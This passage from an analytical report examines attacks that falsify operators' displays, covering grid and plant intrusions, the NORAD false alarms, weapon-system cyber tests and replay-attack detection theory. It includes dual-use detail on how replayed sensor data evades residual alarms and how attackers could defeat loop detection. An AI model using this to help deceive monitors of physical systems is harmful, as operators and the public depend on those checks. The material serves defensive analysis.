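The attackers seem to have planned around how operators would respond to losing their screens. They tried to disable protective relays as well as open breakers. In a reassessment published by Dragos, an industrial security company, Joe Slowik argued that the blackout was only meant to prepare for an attack on the protection itself. He believes the attackers were hoping for a destructive event, SecurityWeek reports. In his reconstruction, operators who had lost their screens would have hurried to restore power by hand onto lines whose protection no longer worked, causing the damage themselves. The attempt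 to disable the relays failed, so nobody knows whether the rest of the plan would have worked. Weapon crews also have fallback procedures, and an attacker who knows them can prepare for the moment when a crew stops trusting its screen.

In 2017 attackers used a program called Triton to try to alter the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers run separately from the ordinary controls and shut the plant down if a reading becomes dangerous. No public account indicates that the attackers falsified the operators' screens. Each controller has several processors that run the same code and compare results. Staff discovered the attack because the controllers shut the plant down when a check found that the processors' code no longer matched. According to later press reports, an earlier shutdown in June had looked like an equipment fault, and staff found the malicious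 program only after a second shutdown in August.

Redundancy exposed the attack here because the attackers failed to change every copy in the same way. The controllers could also respond safely by shutting down, since a stopped petrochemical plant is usually safer than one running without protection. Stopping a weapon prevents a wrongful strike but is not always safe, because a defensive battery that shuts down whenever its computers disagree leaves people unprotected during an attack.

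Slowik (2026), in *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting*, counts the attacks in Kyiv and at the Saudi plant as the only publicly known earlier attacks on industrial protection and safety systems. He judges that both failed to achieve their aims.

### Altered displays in the United States, 2026

The most likely recent case of falsified displays is described in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory the FBI issued with six other American agencies. According to the advisory, attackers reached industrial controllers through the public internet, then copied and altered their program files. The agencies found manipulated data on operators' displays at water, energy and government facilities. The attackers had also disabled alarm and shutdown logic, which let equipment enter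 unsafe conditions without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered file kept the logic that later stages of the process relied on but overrode the instructions that maintained safe limits.

Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The agencies do not describe what any operator saw, how anyone noticed the changes or how long that took.

These omissions matter because "manipulated data" can mean very different things. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into controllers made by the company Unitronics. MITRE's *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024) describes how the group replaced the normal graphics on the controllers' operator panels with its own. This stopped operators from reading the panels but could hardly have convinced them that all was well. The changes in 2026 were vandalism if they were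 of this kind, but much closer to what Stuxnet did if the attackers put plausible false numbers on the screens and silenced the alarms.

The official classifications do not settle the question. The agencies label the campaign "data manipulation", a term from MITRE's catalogue for general computer systems. In its industrial catalogue, MITRE lists the campaign under loss of view and writes only that the changes "may disrupt" what operators see. Y-Security's *T0832 Manipulation of View* (2020), a copy of MITRE's entry on manipulation of view, still listed only Stuxnet and Industroyer in August 2026.

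In late July 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at American water utilities, which could then no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attacks affected at least 12 states. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), crews took the plant offline, the town drew on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. They learned it was an attack only after contacting the state's computer staff.

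Hackers also targeted at least 30 water systems in Minnesota, where utilities shut down the control computers and sent people out to run the equipment by hand, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports that some utilities elsewhere told residents to boil their water. Manual control worked partly because a full tank gives a small town hours to find the fault.

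### How rare replay remains

| Incident | What operators saw | What revealed the problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cursors moving by themselves, then wiped computers | The intruders' visible actions, at once | About 225,000 customers without power for hours; months of manual operation |
| Kyiv, 2016 | No detailed public account | The blackout | About an hour's outage |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | No known falsification | Safety controllers stopped the plant; staff found the cause about two months after the first shutdown | Two shutdowns |
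| US controllers, 2026 | Altered data and missing alarms, details unpublished | Unpublished | Disruption and financial loss at some sites |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | No monitoring of some equipment | In Braham, a pump that had stopped | A couple of hours without the pump in Braham; boil-water notices elsewhere |

Attackers since Stuxnet have mostly seized or blanked screens. MITRE lists nine examples of lost view but only two of manipulated view, and only Stuxnet's involves replayed readings. The count is rough, because Industroyer appears in both lists and classifying each case takes judgment. Moving the Iranian campaign of 2026 to manipulation would change the totals to eight and three. In another of the nine, a 2024 attack on heating controllers in Ukraine, the attackers installed older software that lacked monitoring. The company that analysed the attack reported that the controllers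 also gave inaccurate measurements. Crude false data may therefore be more common than MITRE's count of manipulated view suggests, although a recording played in a loop remains almost unique.

One explanation is that few attackers have the knowledge a convincing replay requires, of how the machinery breaks and what its readings look like on a normal day. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises about forty industrial incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Few of the attackers reached any machinery. One who did, at an Israeli food producer, forced refrigeration valves to stay open, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. The attacker understood refrigeration but made no reported attempt to conceal the valve positions, and instead changed the controller's password to lock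 the operators out. The makers of ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants, did not finish the function meant to raise chlorine levels.

Motive is at least as important. The attackers in Ukraine wanted a blackout that everyone would notice, and people who deface panels want them to be seen. Concealment helps an attacker who needs the machine to keep running while the attack does harm, as Stuxnet's makers did for months. Someone trying to provoke a wrongful strike would also need concealment, but only for the shorter time until the weapon fired, and might want the armed force to take the blame. The rarity of replay in industry is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers would find it worth trying against weapons.

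### False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

The best-known false screens in a military command centre appeared by accident. NORAD, the North American air defence command, used an underground centre in Colorado to collect data on possible missile launches and pass warnings to other command posts. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated its false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980, and Congress's auditors reported on the alarms in 1981.

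On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. The scenario was realistic, so officers had little on their screens to distinguish it from a real attack. The incident is therefore the closest accidental equivalent of a replay attack.

The officers checked the warning against data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which detect missiles in flight. NORAD could consult both without relying on the computer that had received the test data, and neither had detected an attack. The check took about six minutes, during which fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president on board.

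On June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards many more. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose sensors showed no sign of an attack. The missile counts kept changing and differed between command posts, which made them hard to believe. Bomber crews still started their engines as a precaution. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a single failed chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip sometimes turned a zero into a two.

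Critics pointed out that a routine error check on the messages would have caught the altered digits. Such a check compares a message with a short number calculated from its contents. It catches errors caused by a broken chip, but an attacker who can rewrite the message can also recalculate the number. A digital signature is harder to forge because it depends on a secret key.

Both false alarms ended because the officers had independent channels and time to use them. Those channels would have been less dependable against an opponent. Nobody jammed the radars or tied up the telephones in 1979, but the intruders in Ukraine flooded a call centre with calls, and Stuxnet's makers probably tampered with the sensors that would have contradicted the false readings. An opponent would also have avoided the inconsistent numbers that appeared on screens in 1980.

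Whether operators check a false display also depends on what it shows. An officer has an urgent reason to call a radar station when the screen shows many missiles, but no reason to call when it is empty on a quiet night. The NORAD cases therefore show how staff can refute a false alarm, but are little evidence of whether they would ever question a screen that falsely showed no threat. A false target shown to a weapon reviewer falls somewhere between the two, and may not prompt a call at all if it resembles the targets the reviewer expects that day.

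### The claim about Syrian radars in 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft got past Syrian air defences and destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as a nuclear reactor under construction. That autumn David Fulghum and colleagues at the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that Israel had probably used technology like Suter, an American system for breaking into air defence networks. Users of such a system could reportedly see what enemy radars detected and insert false targets. The reports relied largely on unnamed American industry sources and retired officers.

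Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and Robert Knake gave a stronger version in their book *Cyber War* (2010), in which Syrian operators saw an empty sky on their screens. They offered several possible methods, including signals beamed from a drone, hidden code in the air defence software and a tapped cable, which suggests that they did not know which one Israel had used, if any.

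*Aviation Week* also described a more conventional sequence, in which Israel jammed and bombed a radar site near the Turkish border and Syria's radar network then went off the air. If so, the operators lost their display and presumably knew it. Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018 but has not publicly confirmed the story of false pictures, and no Syrian operator appears to have described his screen in public. The aircraft would have got through whether Israel jammed the radar, bombed it, seized the network or falsified the display, so the raid's success doesn't show which happened. The story is plausible, but it is only hearsay evidence that anyone has falsified a military display in combat.

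### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Almost every confirmed case became public because something gave it away, such as a blackout, a moving cursor or a plant that shut itself down. A deception that worked completely would leave no such sign. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts, ten clumsy and ten skilful, and the victims eventually recognise nine of the clumsy ones and one of the skilful ones. Nine of the ten publicly known attempts would then be clumsy, and a reader would conclude that 90 percent of all attempts are, when the true share is half.

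The delays in the known cases suggest that this bias is large. The older version of Stuxnet and the simulation-altering program fast16 both went unrecognised for years, and Help Net Security notes that engineers who received fast16's distorted results had no sign of a problem. The first shutdown at the Saudi plant was mistaken for a fault. The FBI's list of internet addresses that it associates with the Iranian campaign goes back to January 2025, while the earliest date the agencies give for the disruption is March 2026. The list does not show that anyone altered a display in 2025, but victims might have missed activity during that period.

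Industrial companies also often blame malware for ordinary breakdowns, so the SANS investigators at first doubted the Ukrainian reports. They changed their minds after seeing malware samples and learning of interviews with operators who had been present. An attack that showed operators false readings would be harder to confirm, because the operators would have nothing unusual to report and an attacker with that much access could also delete logs, as KillDisk did on some of the Ukrainian computers.

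A wrongful strike would leave an even more misleading record. To learn what the reviewer saw, investigators would probably turn to a recording made by the same system that supplied the display. If an attacker had falsified the data before the system recorded it, the recording would show a convincing target and a reasonable decision. The inquiry might then conclude that the intelligence was poor or the target unusually hard to identify, and investigators would have no reason to examine the console.

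## What official tests of weapon systems found

Attacks on industrial plants usually become public only when something exposes them, so successful deceptions are underreported. Official tests of weapon systems avoid this bias because a military's own specialists carry out the attacks and record what they did and whether the crew noticed, although much of that record stays classified.

The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to examine the weapons the Pentagon was developing. The tests it reviewed took place between 2012 and 2017. GAO notes that the results generally reflect the Pentagon's practices before its more recent reforms, so they are best read as a historical baseline.

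### Who attacked which systems

GAO's auditors read reports by Department of Defense test teams, which play the part of an enemy late in a system's development, when officials are deciding whether to field it. The auditors also interviewed officials from the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine weapon programme offices. The auditors did not attack any systems themselves.

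The audit covered major programmes, which GAO defines as those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy. These include aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites. To keep the report unclassified, GAO did not name the systems or programme offices and kept some examples vague. The Pentagon reviewed the text before publication. Outside readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the systems was an automated weapon or had a console where a person approves engagements. GAO also cautions that each example comes from a single system and that developers may have fixed the weakness before the system entered service.

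Even so, nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions.

### What the test teams could do at the operators' terminals

The test teams demonstrated most of the abilities an attacker would need to falsify a reviewer's display. But GAO describes these abilities in separate examples and does not report that any one team had them all.

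| What the attacker must be able to do | What GAO reports from the tests |
|---|---|
| See what the operator sees | One team took control of operators' terminals and watched their screens in real time |
| Put something on the screen | Another team made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue |
| Change the data in the system | Several teams could copy, change or delete data |
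| Avoid being noticed | Several teams went undetected, one of them for several weeks |
| Get a reviewer to act on a false picture | No published result |

The team that took over the terminals could see the operators' screens live and manipulate the system. It disrupted the system to see how the operators responded, but GAO does not describe their response. Live access matters because an attacker who watches the screen can wait for a suitable moment and respond if the operator becomes suspicious, whereas Stuxnet's loop of recorded readings ran the same way whatever the operators did.

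The message about the quarters was a joke about arcade machines, and anyone who saw it would have known something was wrong. It resembles the defaced panels of the 2023 Unitronics attacks more than a replay. It shows that the team could display its own text on the users' terminals, but not that it could insert a believable aircraft into a radar picture. GAO's wording about copying, changing or deleting data also leaves unclear how many teams altered data and how many only copied it.

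The teams needed little skill to get this far. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary could spend months or years trying. Some programmes had installed commercial software without changing its default password, which the teams looked up on the internet. Another system did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's login details and gain the same privileges.

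Some programmes fared better. One system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who had physical access to the equipment but no permission to use it. GAO's example of the second group is someone touring a Navy ship. A console in a guarded building may therefore still be exposed to visitors and contractors.

One team also found that developers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the remaining ones to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had identified a solution, and blamed the contractor for not carrying it out.

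### What the operators noticed

Operators often noticed nothing. One team made no effort to hide and was deliberately "noisy", and still nobody discovered it.

Automatic warnings did not reliably help. In some tests, the intrusion detection software, which looks for unusual activity on a system, correctly flagged the test team, but the users did not know it had. In another, the software worked and its warning was in view, but the indicator was always red, and operators had seen so many warnings that they no longer reacted. This was reasonable, since a constant warning could not help them recognise an attack.

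One test team restarted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Centrifuge failures at Natanz helped hide Stuxnet in a similar way. A crew used to crashes would probably also dismiss a display that briefly froze or jumped, which might be the only visible sign of substituted data.

In several tests, system logs recorded the team's activity, but the operators did not review them. One system had no documented procedure for reviewing its logs.

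Knowing about an attack did not always help the operators either. In one test they spotted the team's attempts to break in and tried to block them, but the team easily got around their measures. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. When operators missed an attack, the test team told them about it in order to assess their response. Some of the evidence on how crews respond therefore comes from crews who had been told of the attack, and crews without that help would presumably do worse.

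For a supervisor who has seconds to halt an engagement, these results are as worrying as the undetected intrusions, because the supervisor cannot wait for outside specialists.

These tests measured whether operators noticed an intruder in the system, which is different from noticing a false reading. A crew might miss every sign of an intrusion and still reject a false target because it contradicts a radio report, while a crew that caught most intruders might trust whatever the ones it missed put on the screen. GAO's findings are therefore only indirect evidence of whether operators would notice a false reading.

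### The dispute over realism

Some programme officials did not accept the results. Officials from one programme said the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and said a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out the problem areas.

GAO put these objections to officials at test organisations and the NSA, who dismissed them. The officials said that adversaries do not face the time and budget limits that test teams do. They said the teams' extra information and access make up for those limits and let a short test represent a moderately or highly capable attacker.

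The reply is partly convincing. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Stuxnet's makers evidently acquired detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz, and a state planning to attack a weapon could do the same. The objection also doesn't apply to findings that needed no inside help, such as default passwords that anyone could look up. But a team that starts with generous access may skip the early steps of a break-in, which might have alerted the operators. The tests are good evidence of what a patient attacker could do, but they provide little evidence of how often real attackers succeed.

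Other limits made the tests easier on the systems than a real attack would have been. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not attack special components such as industrial control systems. On one system, they could not attack the contractor's corporate networks, although the system used them. Other tests restricted or simulated the links to outside systems. Much of what a weapon crew sees on its displays comes through such links, and a test that simulates them cannot show whether an attacker could corrupt the data they carry.

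Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Several pointed out that their systems typically had no direct internet connection. GAO answers that attackers have other ways in, such as a weapon's radio and radar receivers. As evidence of security, officials from one agency listed the measures they had installed, but they could not point to test results.

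### Results since 2018

ExecutiveGov's *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* summarises the fiscal 2018 annual report to Congress from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E said that the Pentagon's "red teams", which imitate enemy hackers, were finding networks harder to breach, but estimated that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities.

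DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) similarly reports that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. It adds that the teams need more resources, so the difficulty may reflect stronger defences, overstretched teams or both.

In the same report, DOT&E rates survivability, which covers physical as well as electronic attack. It judged six of the 12 systems it assessed in fiscal 2025 survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish that this increase from 30 to 50 percent is a real improvement, because if the true share had stayed at 30 percent, six or more of 12 would still have been judged survivable about one time in eight. Where systems fell short, the main cause was vulnerability to cyberattack.

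DOT&E judged only 16 of 26 test programmes fully adequate. The recurring limitations it lists include networks or subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing, a restriction GAO had also described seven years earlier.

DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, many of them during military exercises. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams targeted them, which DOT&E attributes to an onboard defence team and responses prepared before each assessment. Crews can evidently learn to report intrusions, but these crews had fresh guidance for the assessments. DOT&E also found deficiencies in how ships reported and classified incidents.

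The test results most relevant to the reviewer's display appear only in a classified DOT&E report of February 2025. DOT&E assessed the security of two systems on the F-22 fighter that help a pilot tell friend from enemy: the transponder that answers coded identification signals, and Link 16, a radio network through which aircraft share what they detect. An attacker who corrupted either could make a friendly aircraft look hostile without tampering with the pilot's screen.

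DOT&E has meanwhile lost much of its capacity. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports DOT&E's January 2025 warning that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and cyberattack. That May, the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian staff. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within about a month and rose to 45 by January 2026. The cyber programme fell from ten positions to five and then returned to nine, so it lost less than most programmes.

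The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes had ended or merged with others, while the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the rest. According to GAO's interviews, the loss of expertise raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, and gaps had emerged in electronic warfare. Electronic warfare includes jamming and false radar signals, which are common ways to deceive a sensor.

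In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, citing operational security. The reports were still online on August 17, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that posted links to them.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

A leaked 2025 memo gives a rare view of how officials judged the security of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the U.S. Army's new software and data network for commanders and their units. Commanders see a battle through NGC2, so false data in it could influence which targets they choose and what information a weapon's crew receives, although it is not itself a weapon. In July 2025 the Army announced a prototype award to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025).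 Anduril's partners included Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*, reported for Reuters on an internal memo about the prototype. Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official who assessed security risks for the Army, signed the memo on September 5. He described "fundamental security" problems and wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or "verify that the software itself is secure". He recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection.

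Each complaint is relevant to the problem of false displays. If any authorised user can reach all the data, one stolen account exposes all of it. If the system keeps no record of what users do, investigators cannot later find out who changed a target's position. If nobody can verify the software, a commander has no good reason to trust the program that draws the map.

The Army and the companies disputed how much of this still applied. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports the Army's position that the memo concerned an early version and that the Army had since mitigated the risks. The other replies come from a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Anduril said the memo reflected an outdated state of the project and that the company had addressed the issues. Palantir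 said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work.

These replies are plausible, since early prototypes often lack controls that developers add later. The memo was a risk assessment, and nobody has reported that an attacker exploited the flaws or altered data. But the replies come from organisations with an interest in the programme's success, and the public has no independent test results to check them against.

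In June 2026 the Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril leading work on the shared data layer and Palantir still a partner. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* reports that after trials at Fort Irwin, California, in July, leaders called the system "ready to scale". Those trials focused on how quickly commanders could make decisions, and faster decisions leave less time to check whether the data are genuine.

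### The test that nobody has published

None of these public reports measures whether a trained reviewer would approve a wrong engagement based on falsified data. To find out, testers would need to show reviewers a series of engagements on a realistic console, falsify the display in some of them without warning, and compare the decisions. If reviewers refused 90 of 100 wrongful engagements with an accurate display and 20 of 100 with a falsified one, the attack would have removed most of the protection that review provides. These figures are invented, and no official source gives real ones.

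Ordinary testing is not set up to show how people respond to falsified displays. Commands that host exercises worry about disrupting training, and DOT&E reports that they allow red teams only controlled, low-impact effects. Feeding a headquarters a false target to see whether it orders a strike would hardly count as low-impact. DOT&E plans to seek approval for a wider range of effects in future exercises, which might make such a test possible.

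Surveys, the usual way of evaluating how people and equipment work together, would also miss the deception. DOT&E writes that they are often the only means of assessing operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A reviewer who had just been deceived into approving a false target would probably rate the console as clear and easy to use. To detect the error, testers would have to compare each decision with what was really there.

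The armed forces may have run such tests in secret, perhaps in simulators. Their published work shows that attackers took over operators' terminals on at least one major American system, and that crews on several others failed to notice intruders. Outsiders have to rely on laboratory experiments for evidence about the decision itself.

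## What theory says can be detected from data that may be false

Even without a published test of reviewers, a short proof from probability theory shows how well anyone could detect false data from the display alone. Control theory shows when software with a model of how the machine behaves can do better, and how long it needs.

### The limit for a reviewer who sees only the screen

Suppose reviewers approve 95 of every 100 engagements that deserve approval. An attacker shows them false displays for engagements that do not deserve approval. If the false displays, taken together, have the same mix of targets, image quality and accompanying data as the displays of legitimate cases, the reviewers will also approve 95 of every 100 false cases.

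If false cases produce each display as often as legitimate cases do, a reviewer who relies on the display will approve both at the same rate. Let *a*(*s*) be the probability that the reviewer approves on seeing display *s*, *P*(*s*) the share of legitimate cases that produce *s*, and *F*(*s*) the share of false cases that do. The approval rate for legitimate cases is the sum of *P*(*s*) × *a*(*s*) over all possible displays, and the rate for false cases is the sum of *F*(*s*) × *a*(*s*). If *P* and *F* are the same, so are the sums. This is true for any *a*(*s*), however well trained or suspicious the reviewer is, and also for software that advises the reviewer from the same data. Reviewers who refused 90 percent of perfect fakes would also refuse 90 percent of legitimate engagements.

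Most fakes have flaws. Statisticians measure the difference between the distributions of fake and genuine displays by their total variation distance, *d*, which is the largest gap, over all sets of displays, between a set's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If one fake in ten carries an impossible timestamp and the fakes otherwise match the genuine displays, *d* is 0.1.

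The gap between the two approval rates is the sum of [*P*(*s*) − *F*(*s*)] × *a*(*s*). Since *a*(*s*) lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most *d*, which it reaches when the reviewer approves every display that is more common among legitimate cases and refuses all the others. When *d* is 0.1, reviewers who approve 95 percent of genuine cases will therefore approve at least 85 percent of fakes. In the timestamp example, a reviewer who caught every bad timestamp would still approve 95 percent of the remaining nine-tenths, or 85.5 percent of all fakes, compared with 95 percent for a reviewer who never looked at timestamps.

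Flaws in a deception accumulate the longer the attacker has to keep it up. If *d* is 0.1 for each of ten independent screens, the distance for all ten together can be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If *d* is exactly 0 for the whole sequence, watching for longer does not make the deception easier to detect.

A looped recording is easier to detect over a longer stretch of data. Every screen in Stuxnet's 21-second loop was once genuine, but two hours of the loop differ greatly from two hours of live readings. Suppose the last digit of a reading flickers each second among four equally likely values. The chance that two given 21-second stretches match exactly is then one in 4²¹, or about one in 4.4 trillion. A day of one-second readings contains about 3.7 billion pairs of such stretches, so the chance of any accidental match is below one in a thousand. Software that searched for exact repeats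 would find the loop almost at once and seldom raise a false alarm.

Real readings drift slowly, so they match by accident more often, and the search would need longer stretches. It fails if the readings are steady to the last stored digit, because every stretch then matches every other. An attacker could also evade the search by adding a little fresh noise to each copy, or by playing a long recording only once. To find a single replay, the software would need an archive from the day of the recording, stored where the attacker could not change it.

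### Second reviewers and independent channels

Armed forces might respond to the danger by requiring two people to approve each engagement. If both see the same screen and each independently approves 95 percent of genuine cases, together they approve 90.25 percent of genuine cases and the same share of perfect fakes. Adding a reviewer lowers both rates equally because any way of combining the votes is still a rule for turning a display into a decision, and the proof covers all such rules. A majority vote of 20 reviewers would be no better at telling the cases apart.

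Extra reviewers can help when the fakes are flawed and people overlook the flaws. If each reviewer notices a bad timestamp half the time, at least one of two reviewers working independently will notice it three-quarters of the time. The pair can get closer to the limit that *d* sets but cannot exceed it.

An independent source of information raises the limit on what reviewers can detect. Suppose a patrol can see the truck near the depot from the earlier example, and that it confirms 90 percent of genuine targets and mistakenly confirms 10 percent of false ones. If reviewers may approve only targets that the patrol has confirmed, and approve 95 percent of those, they approve 85.5 percent of genuine targets and 9.5 percent of false ones. The screens alone are as indistinguishable as before, but when screen and patrol report are considered together, the distance between the distributions for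 genuine and false targets is at least 0.8. Reviewers also refuse about ten more legitimate engagements in every hundred under this rule.

These figures are invented, and they hold only if the patrol's errors are unrelated to what the attacker shows on the screen. A patrol that identified the truck from a tablet on the same network would confirm fakes as readily as real targets, so its report would add nothing. What the reviewer knows from other sources is also a weak independent channel. For example, footage of dry ground will look wrong to someone who knows that it has rained there all night.

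### The replay model

Software that checks a plant's readings has an advantage over the reviewer in the proof, because it has access to the commands the plant received and can calculate what the readings should be. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) analyses whether such a check would detect replayed readings. In its model, an attacker takes over the sensors of a plant in steady operation, records the readings for a while, and repeats them while sending harmful commands. The paper compares this to intruders recording and replaying security video. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, restates the model and its main theorems.

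In the model, the next state of a process depends on its present state, the command and random disturbances, and a sensor measures the state with some error. In a water tank, for example, the state is the distance of the water level from its target in centimetres. Each second the level changes by the amount the pump command orders, plus a random disturbance with variance 0.36. The sensor's error has variance 0.4.

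A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the next level from its latest estimate and the pump command.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new reading, which gives the residual.
3. It corrects the prediction by a fixed share of the residual, called the filter gain.

The best gain for this tank is 0.6, which gives the residual a variance of 1. Each second, the controller makes the pump remove half of the estimated deviation, so the closed-loop factor is 0.5.

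A chi-square alarm squares each residual, divides it by its normal variance and adds up the results over a window of recent readings. When nothing is wrong, the sum follows a chi-square distribution, with an average of 1 for a single reading and 10 for a window of ten. The engineer picks a threshold based on the acceptable false alarm rate. With ten readings, a threshold of 18.3 flags 5 percent of normal windows.

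Whether the alarm can detect a replay depends on one number,

*A* = closed-loop factor × (1 − filter gain × output gain),

where the output gain is the change in the reading for each unit of change in the state, here 1. For the tank, *A* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

During the attack, the filter receives the same readings as on the day of the recording, so its predictions differ from that day's only because it began from a different estimate. Each second, the correction towards the shared reading removes 60 percent of the gap between the two predictions, and the controller's halving of the estimate halves what is left. The gap therefore shrinks to a fifth of its size every second, from 1 centimetre to 0.2 and then to 0.04. The residuals are then practically the same as on the original day, so the alarm sounds as often as it did then. The detection rate has fallen to the false alarm rate of 5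 percent, which is also what the identical-screen argument gives for a reviewer who refuses 5 percent of genuine cases.

The replay can be caught only in its first moments, and the chance of catching it is small in steady operation. The initial mismatch is typically about half a centimetre, which raises the alarm's average from 1 to 1.24 for the first reading and to 1.01 for the second. Stuxnet waited for steady operation, which kept this mismatch small.

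Meanwhile nothing regulates the real tank, because the pump follows commands calculated from old readings. Even if the attacker sends no harmful commands, chance disturbances build up uncorrected. After 100 seconds the level is typically about ten times as far from its target as usual, while the display still shows normal readings.

When *A* is unstable, which for a single number means larger than 1 in size, the gap grows. If *A* is 1.2, a gap of 0.1 centimetres would reach nearly 4 centimetres after 20 readings, and the alarm would soon be almost certain to sound. In a process with one state and one sensor, *A* is always stable, because a working controller and a Kalman filter each contribute a factor smaller than 1. In larger plants, *A* is a matrix, which can be unstable even when the controller and the filter both work properly, though few engineers would rely on this. Yaghooti, Romagnoli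 and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, call the alarm "completely useless" against replay when *A* is stable.

### The physical watermark

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a way to distinguish live data from a recording. The controller adds a small random change, called a physical watermark, to every command. The filter includes this change in its prediction, so normal residuals stay the same size. A recording shows the process responding to earlier random changes, so it does not match the prediction.

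Suppose the watermark moves the tank's level by a random amount each second, typically half a centimetre (variance 0.25). During a replay, the gap between the two filters still shrinks to a fifth of its size each second, but the watermarks now also add a new random change. The accumulated effect of one watermark has variance 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.26. The current watermark affects the prediction and the old one affects the recording, so the gap has twice this variance, 0.52. The alarm's average therefore rises from 1 to about 1.52 per reading, or from 10 to 15.2 over ten readings.

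This agrees with the theorem in the survey by Liu and colleagues. For *m* sensors, the average rises from *m* to *m* + 2 tr(*C*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*CU*), where *C* is the output gain, *P* is the residual's normal variance and *U* is the accumulated variance of one watermark. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the trace of a single number is the number itself. Yaghooti and colleagues give the same formula.

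Some replays may not set off the alarm even though the average is higher. The rates below assume that successive readings are independent, which is nearly true in this example.

| Readings in the window | Average of the alarm, normal | Average of the alarm, replay | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Replays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.2 | 18.3 | About 28% |
| 100 | 100 | 152 | 124.3 | About 90% |

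Without a watermark, the last column would read 5 percent in both rows.

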